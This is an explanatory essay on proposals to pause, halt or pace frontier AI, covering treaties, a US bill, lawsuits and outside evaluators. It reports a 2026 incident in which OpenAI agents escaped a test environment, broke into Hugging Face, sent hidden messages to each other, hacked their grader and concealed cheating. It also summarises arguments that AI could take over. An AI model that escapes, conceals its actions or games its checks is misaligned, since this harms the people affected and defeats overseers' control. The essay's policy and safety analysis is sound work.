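# Pausing frontier AI development: the proposals, the Asilomar precedent and the states that might not join

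## What a pause on frontier AI would stop, and who has asked for one

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary stop to a defined part of the work that produces the most capable AI models. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work on their successors, so what counts as frontier changes every few months. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in March 2023, is now far behind the frontier. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Meta and regulators used the term to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology.

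Researchers and campaigners have asked for a stop to frontier AI development since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began asking for something milder. Most of these proposals would restrict the development of new models and leave alone the AI that people already use.

### How a frontier model gets made

Development starts with pretraining. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment in its internal numbers. To make the model useful, the developer then trains it further by rewarding it for following instructions, solving problems and declining dangerous requests. The last stage is deployment, or release to users. For example, Google (2023) said in May 2023 that its Gemini model was still in training and would be released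 in various sizes after fine-tuning and safety tests.

A ban on releasing models is much weaker than a ban on training them, because a company could go on building stronger models and using them in-house. Months can pass between the end of training and release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an MIT audience that the company had waited six months with GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A release ban would not have covered one of the two, which was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

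A pause on training needs a definition of how much training is too much, and most definitions use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. People count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Chips are easier to track than ideas or data because they are expensive physical objects from a handful of suppliers. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped lead the 2023 campaign for a pause, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the big chip facilities draw megawatts of power and are visible from space. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from greater scale. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵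 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

Compute is the easiest part of frontier development to measure, but estimates of it are still imprecise. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from outside the companies, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it labels many of its other figures low-precision, and one or two are speculative. A threshold fixed in law would also cover more and more unremarkable models over time. The first model past 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. On the trend the group extrapolated, there would be around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The same threshold would miss an efficient model that improved by means other than scale. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, reported that Altman was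 already predicting the end of the era of giant models in April 2023 and expected to improve them "in other ways".

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and working out what the results mean). *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that as of May the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Humans still chose which problems to work on. Full recursive self-improvement would mean a system that designs and builds its own successor without help,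 and that successor would do the same, faster.

Not everyone finds this alarming. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted by Scientific American, complained that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". But even if the prospect is distant, it makes a pause harder to define. Rules about giant training runs are based on the assumption that people do the research between runs. If thousands of AI agents do it instead, much of the acceleration could come from experiments too small to cross any threshold.

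### Four things that people call a pause

Favaro and Clark say a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. People use the word "pause" for arrangements that would differ widely on these points.

A voluntary stop binds only the companies that agree to it. They choose what it forbids, and it ends on a set date or when they change their minds. OpenAI has a standing promise of this kind. Its safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts told Fortune the Hugging Face break-in may have reached that level. OpenAI itself decides whether the level has been reached, and it has not confirmed that the break-in did so.

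A national law binds every developer within one country, whether or not they agree to it. It could forbid training above a compute threshold or any attempt to build a particular kind of system, and it would last until it expired, was repealed, or ended because of a regulator's finding. It cannot bind a laboratory abroad, although export controls, which legally limit sales of AI chips and the machines that make them to other countries, can make that laboratory's work slower and more expensive.

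A treaty to pause frontier AI would bind only the states that join, and they would then have to impose the pause on their own companies. Treaties can forbid the same things as national laws and can end on agreed conditions, but they can also end because a party withdraws. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, as evidence that states can develop ways to check on each other.

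"Moratorium" is the general word for such a suspension, whether voluntary or required by law, usually lasting until some condition is met. A halt is stricter because it has no end date and lifts only when its safety conditions are met, which might never happen.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it "does not mean halting model training". Under the plan in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a company could not move on until it had taken adequate time to make its models safe and outside evaluators had confirmed this. Anthropic has committed to letting such evaluators in, but limits on the rate of progress would need agreement across the industry and then between governments. Because pacing limits the rate of progress, it needs no end date, but it does need a way to measure that rate. Leicht and Singer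 (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has not agreed on one. It could measure what models can do, or how a company divides its compute between serving customers and building the next system.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, made "pause" the common term for these proposals with an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce.

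The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed, and the institute had consulted both on the drafting. Early on, pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. The count eventually reached 31,810.

The letter made a simple demand with little detail. At the same MIT event, Altman complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Nobody had said how to tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter, staff suggested training compute as a proxy and a threshold as one option, but gave no number. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as their precedent.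 They also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and conceded that the governance work would take longer than that. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that a pause short enough not to harm the leaders would have ended before the rules were ready.

No major company announced a pause. Amazon unveiled its Titan models in April, and Google launched PaLM 2 in May. Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2, and Hurst (2023), in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, cited these two models as evidence that more companies had joined the race. In September Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the episode to a starting gun. Within weeks of signing the letter, Musk had reportedly incorporated a new AI company and bought thousands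 of chips to train its own model. The company, xAI, later built Grok-3.

Most of this broke nothing that the signatories had asked for. Few people rated PaLM 2, Llama 2 or Claude 2 above GPT-4, and the letter did not cover investment. OpenAI also appeared to be complying with the request not to train a stronger model. Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", but he said this to correct an early draft of the letter, and nothing suggests that the letter was the reason. Gemini may have been an exception. Google said in May that the model was still in training, and outside analysts later estimated that its largest version used more than three times GPT-4's compute. If that was the version in training, Google was doing what the letter asked it to stop, judged by compute, the institute's own proxy.

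Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make it respectable to ask for one. The campaign did well by that measure. The letter was cited at a US Senate hearing, the European Parliament sent a formal reply, and Britain called a summit on frontier AI for that November. The campaign also irritated people whose help it needed. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the authors were "virtue signaling" and had hurt their own cause. When the six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws.

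Amodei later objected that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently on their own, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for laboratory research, but a weaker one to the signatories' other purpose, which was to allow time to set up auditors and regulators.

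### The calls since then

- On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.
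- On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's paper, which argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and said that Anthropic expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.
- On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies, eventually 1,386 of them, asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.
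- On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, as Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported.

The 2025 statement called for a halt in the strict sense, aimed at AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among the signatories, an indication of how broad the support was. The statement has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures. The 2026 calls came from inside the industry, from people with far more power to slow development, and they asked for less. The July signers wanted to be able to pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier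 Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the letter worked partly because it used "pacing" rather than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown".

People who run these companies ask Washington for help in slowing down because, according to the July signers, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped training tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would continue to advance the frontier. Favaro and Clark, who work at Anthropic, accept this. They write that one lab could start a pause at once, but "it would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Companies do sometimes hold back anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted this but doubted that restraint would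 last among firms with so much money at stake and no assurance about their competitors.

The same applies to countries. If Congress stopped every American lab, Chinese labs could keep going. President Donald Trump, asked in September whether the industry should slow down, said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering".

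Proof that rivals have stopped is more likely to persuade a competitor that fears losing than one that wants to win. Anthropic says that it would prefer everyone to slow down, and that it continues because it cannot verify what the others are doing. If that is so, reliable proof that they had stopped should be enough for Anthropic to stop too. A government that sees AI as a race worth winning might treat even perfect proof that its rival had stopped as a chance to get ahead.

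## The case for a halt by law and treaty

Supporters of a halt think nobody can win the race to build superhuman AI. If such an AI would escape its builders' control, the first government to have one gains nothing. Supporters want a halt that covers everyone and lasts until somebody can show how to continue development safely.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, has made this case the longest, most prominently in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a treaty. The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement endorsed the conclusion, but not necessarily all of MIRI's reasoning. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have turned a version of the proposal into a bill.

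### Why they want a full stop

MIRI's technical governance team sets out the argument in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend, or how to check that it has them.
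3. A superintelligence with other goals could take control from humans permanently, and this would plausibly kill everyone.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which round of training will produce one.
5. Development therefore has to stop well short of that point, in every country, until someone can show that it is safe to continue.

The timing looks less speculative now than when Scher and colleagues wrote. They cited forecasters whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

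The argument depends mostly on the second premise, about goals. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and no engineer can write a goal into them directly. Researchers call the problem of getting the goals right alignment. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are failing at much easier versions of it, since users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent this. These failures are good evidence that developers lack reliable control, but weaker evidence that a far more capable model would try to take over, a claim that Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend.

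The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 bears on both points. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. The incident combined escape, coordination and concealment, which had been mostly hypothetical steps in MIRI's scenario, although cheating on a test is far from a bid for power.

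Engineers usually learn from accidents, but MIRI argues that nobody would survive a disaster caused by superintelligence to try again. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or even wars that AI provoked. But a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

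The case for a halt does not require catastrophe to be close to certain. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Scher and colleagues write that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The estimates of AI risk are guesses, and collecting many of them does not produce a measurement. Still, anyone who rejects the argument has to hold either that the risk is tiny or that a halt would not reduce it, and the second position is much easier to defend.

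The demand that the halt cover every country rests on estimates of how soon the next developer would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next contender might need a couple of years. Some company heads have said they would accept a stop on similar terms. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

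### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty in full, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so the treaty limits compute instead.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises, and may use only techniques from an approved list.
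- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- For models that already exist, the draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

The treaty's compute ceiling is low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 64 times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but would lose the next generation, though the treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

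A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft would give each country 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for approved work. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in under three hours, so the draft also provides for resident inspectors, cameras and other checks on how the chips are used.

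The most drastic provision restricts research, because better algorithms weaken the compute limit. They have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and sixteen chips could complete it in a week without anyone's permission. The draft therefore restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train, training methods that would evade monitoring, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. States must not let anyone fund, publish or teach research that is prohibited outright. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal.

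Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend them as unavoidable. They count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to keep track of. Their main legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how the hydrogen bomb works. They also cite the Asilomar conference, which is less similar because the biologists there agreed to restrict their own experiments, while this draft would have governments punish researchers who may not agree to the restrictions.

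The United States and China would run the arrangement through an executive council, and each could veto any decision. Other states would join later. A technical body under the council would manage inspections and could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against states that stayed outside or cheated.

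Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. They outline six stages by which it might grow, as a possible path rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems and give advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify compliance. The treaty would not take effect until the fourth stage. In the last two stages, they would solve the safety problems and then carefully build superintelligence.

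Gradual steps make diplomatic sense, but this draft goes out of date quickly. It focuses on training because, as of August 2025, it was not clear that existing models could advance AI research much just by running. Scher and colleagues write that once models can do that, governments must also control how people use them, which requires more invasive monitoring. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. A treaty signed now would probably need controls that its drafters had hoped to avoid, and one signed after three years of confidence-building would need more.

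The proposal has grown considerably since Miotti's (2023) draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which also set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Miotti's treaty, however, would ban the possession and use of systems above the ceiling as well as their development. Outside estimates of GPT-4's compute put it above the ceiling, so the treaty would have outlawed it. The treaty does not restrict research, and it relies on a conference in Geneva, held at least once a year, to revise the thresholds as algorithms improve. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and an agency yet to be negotiated would enforce the rules. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could have taken effect without the United States or China. Scher and colleagues' version is much harder for states to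 sign, mainly because it tries to close these gaps.

### A bill and a lawsuit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would impose a halt within the United States. Its sponsors argue that promises have not worked. Sanders's office says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. The bill would make stopping a legal duty and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

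The Sanders bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from early September, set a lower threshold that included systems that only match humans across "a broad range" of tasks. The pause covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced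 AI.

A third category causes the trouble. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to do both. By the sponsors' account, the bill would therefore outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. The criminal penalties apply to people who break the law recklessly as well as to those who break it intentionally.

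Reason is right about the wording. A supporter could reply that a law that left today's models alone would be pointless if they already have dangerous abilities. But a ban on possession goes beyond a pause, and it is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' plan for the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, because someone has to possess a model to repair it. A narrower bill could separate new development from existing systems. Casar moved partway towards one in November by calling for a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement that might attract Republicans. The full bill uses that term once without defining it, and nobody has yet supplied the definition a skinny bill would need.

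The bill has some support inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Cappelletti also thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Even if it passed, a Chinese company would catch up in about half a year, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. The sponsors seem to recognise this, because the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence abroad.

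Other opponents of frontier development have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further work on the most advanced models, according to a Claims Journal report that month. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A lawsuit is attractive because it needs no votes in Congress. But a win would bind only the companies they sued, so it would run into the same problem sooner than the bill would.

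### How a halt would end

Critics argue that a halt with no test for ending it would become permanent. The proposals all address how the limits would be lifted, but they differ on who decides and what happens if nobody can agree.

| Proposal | What would lift the limits | Who decides | Leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Compelling evidence that the new agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence | The agency | Six months' notice |
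| Scher and colleagues | Suggested: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus, strong controls on misuse, a monitored global project | The US and China, each with a veto | Twelve months' notice and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A fully staffed department with clear rules; the ban on superintelligence stays | The new department, in effect | Repeal by Congress |

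The bill's condition for ending the pause is the easiest to check and has the least to do with safety. A department can fill its posts and publish rules even if no one has solved alignment. A president who disliked AI could also prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving a few posts unfilled.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, grades seven kinds of exit condition on how accurately they track the real risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed date rates high for verifiability and precedent, medium for sovereignty and low for accuracy. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to resume development at full speed. A period without AI accidents would also be easy to observe, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage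 an accident, and good behaviour from weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones would behave. Finke rates only progress in safety research and in society's readiness high for accuracy, but that condition is hard to specify.

One of Finke's examples shows how hard it is to choose a test for ending a halt. In 2025 Anthropic reported that testers had spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and that none had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people got through every question within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have approved a system that outsiders could still break.

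Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the signatories had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builder has taken to finish a frontier data centre.

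Scher and colleagues want a long record of solved alignment problems, but they also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that a failure would be irreversible. Researchers working under a halt could build a record on today's models, which offer far more to study than those of 2023 did. But somebody will eventually have to extrapolate from those results to the systems that the treaty is meant to prevent.

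Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, would reduce that gap by delaying the pause until AI is more capable. Researchers would then have stronger systems to examine and perhaps use for alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that developers cannot predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so they might stop too late. They add that chips would spread in the meantime, and that the early systems might not be trustworthy or controllable enough to help with the research. These objections are strong if developers have to guess when to stop, but they weaken somewhat as developers get better at measuring capabilities. The choice between the two plans therefore depends heavily on how good those measurements are.

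A halt without an exit test is at least as likely to collapse early, for reasons unconnected with safety, as to last forever. States leave a treaty when they decide that it no longer suits them. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies an achievement that would end it, yet several ended anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 lapsed after Japan gave notice, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, has expired.

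But the charge is largely fair against the MIRI draft, which is harder to leave than an ordinary treaty. A country that left would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and would still face attack if it resumed dangerous work. Within the agreement, either the United States or China could block any increase in the limits. If one of them was behind in AI and preferred the freeze, it could keep the limits in place without making any argument about safety.

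Finke's expiry date removes the problem, but MIRI could not accept it. If the parties deadlocked, the limits would lapse whether or not anyone had solved alignment, and on MIRI's premises nobody could correct that mistake. Finke's assumption that the limit would rise in steps offers a more promising answer. Governments would have to agree on what would justify, say, tripling the compute limit, which nobody has yet specified, and then examine the resulting models closely before considering another increase. They could do this without agreeing today on what would make superintelligence safe.

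## The case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei agrees with MIRI that AI is improving faster than anyone is learning to control it. He favors a different remedy because he thinks the danger depends heavily on how carefully companies build AI. If he is right, they can keep training new models as long as they go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar. MIRI would reply that if nobody can tell which round of training will cause the disaster, slowing down only postpones it.

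### The September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* borrows its key phrase from the July statement by AI company employees. One of Amodei's two reasons for writing it was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which supports him on this.

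His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is a guess, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that equally unruly agents become more dangerous as they become more capable, which is hard to dispute. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

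Amodei thinks extra time is useful now, though it was not in 2023, because today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. Researchers can therefore study how such behaviour arises and test ways to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology. How much the extra time would reduce the risk depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones, which MIRI doubts.

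The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

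Amodei thinks the most feasible global deal would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. The comparison is a little generous, because a missile cap can leave two countries equal, whereas a speed limit on both preserves the lead of whichever is ahead.

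The AI Futures Project put international coordination first in its Plan A. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* says that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice. Congress could pass a law without waiting for China to agree.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

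Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry, but he still wants a law requiring them.

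His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can threaten huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the company's funders paid evaluators that much, he argues, they would hardly be independent, and if they earned a fifth of it, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

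METR has already done a version of this work. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

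Hiding that is sensible if the aim is to slow the industry down, and bank supervisors keep secrets too. But a supervisor who finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it. METR can only publish what Anthropic allows and hope somebody acts on it, so Karpf is right that access without legal force is a weak check.

More broadly, Karpf objects to AI companies setting their own pace at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions. He writes that all of the proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

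### A proposed law and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei met part of that complaint by outlining a federal law, in Part 2 of the essay. It would have five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test and audit models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
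- The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last of these amounts to a conditional pause, since a company that reached a threshold would have to stop until its safety work caught up. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages the others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

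His proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait substantially longer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how little this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will produce a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, less than three months. The effective delay could be even shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the previous model during the waits.

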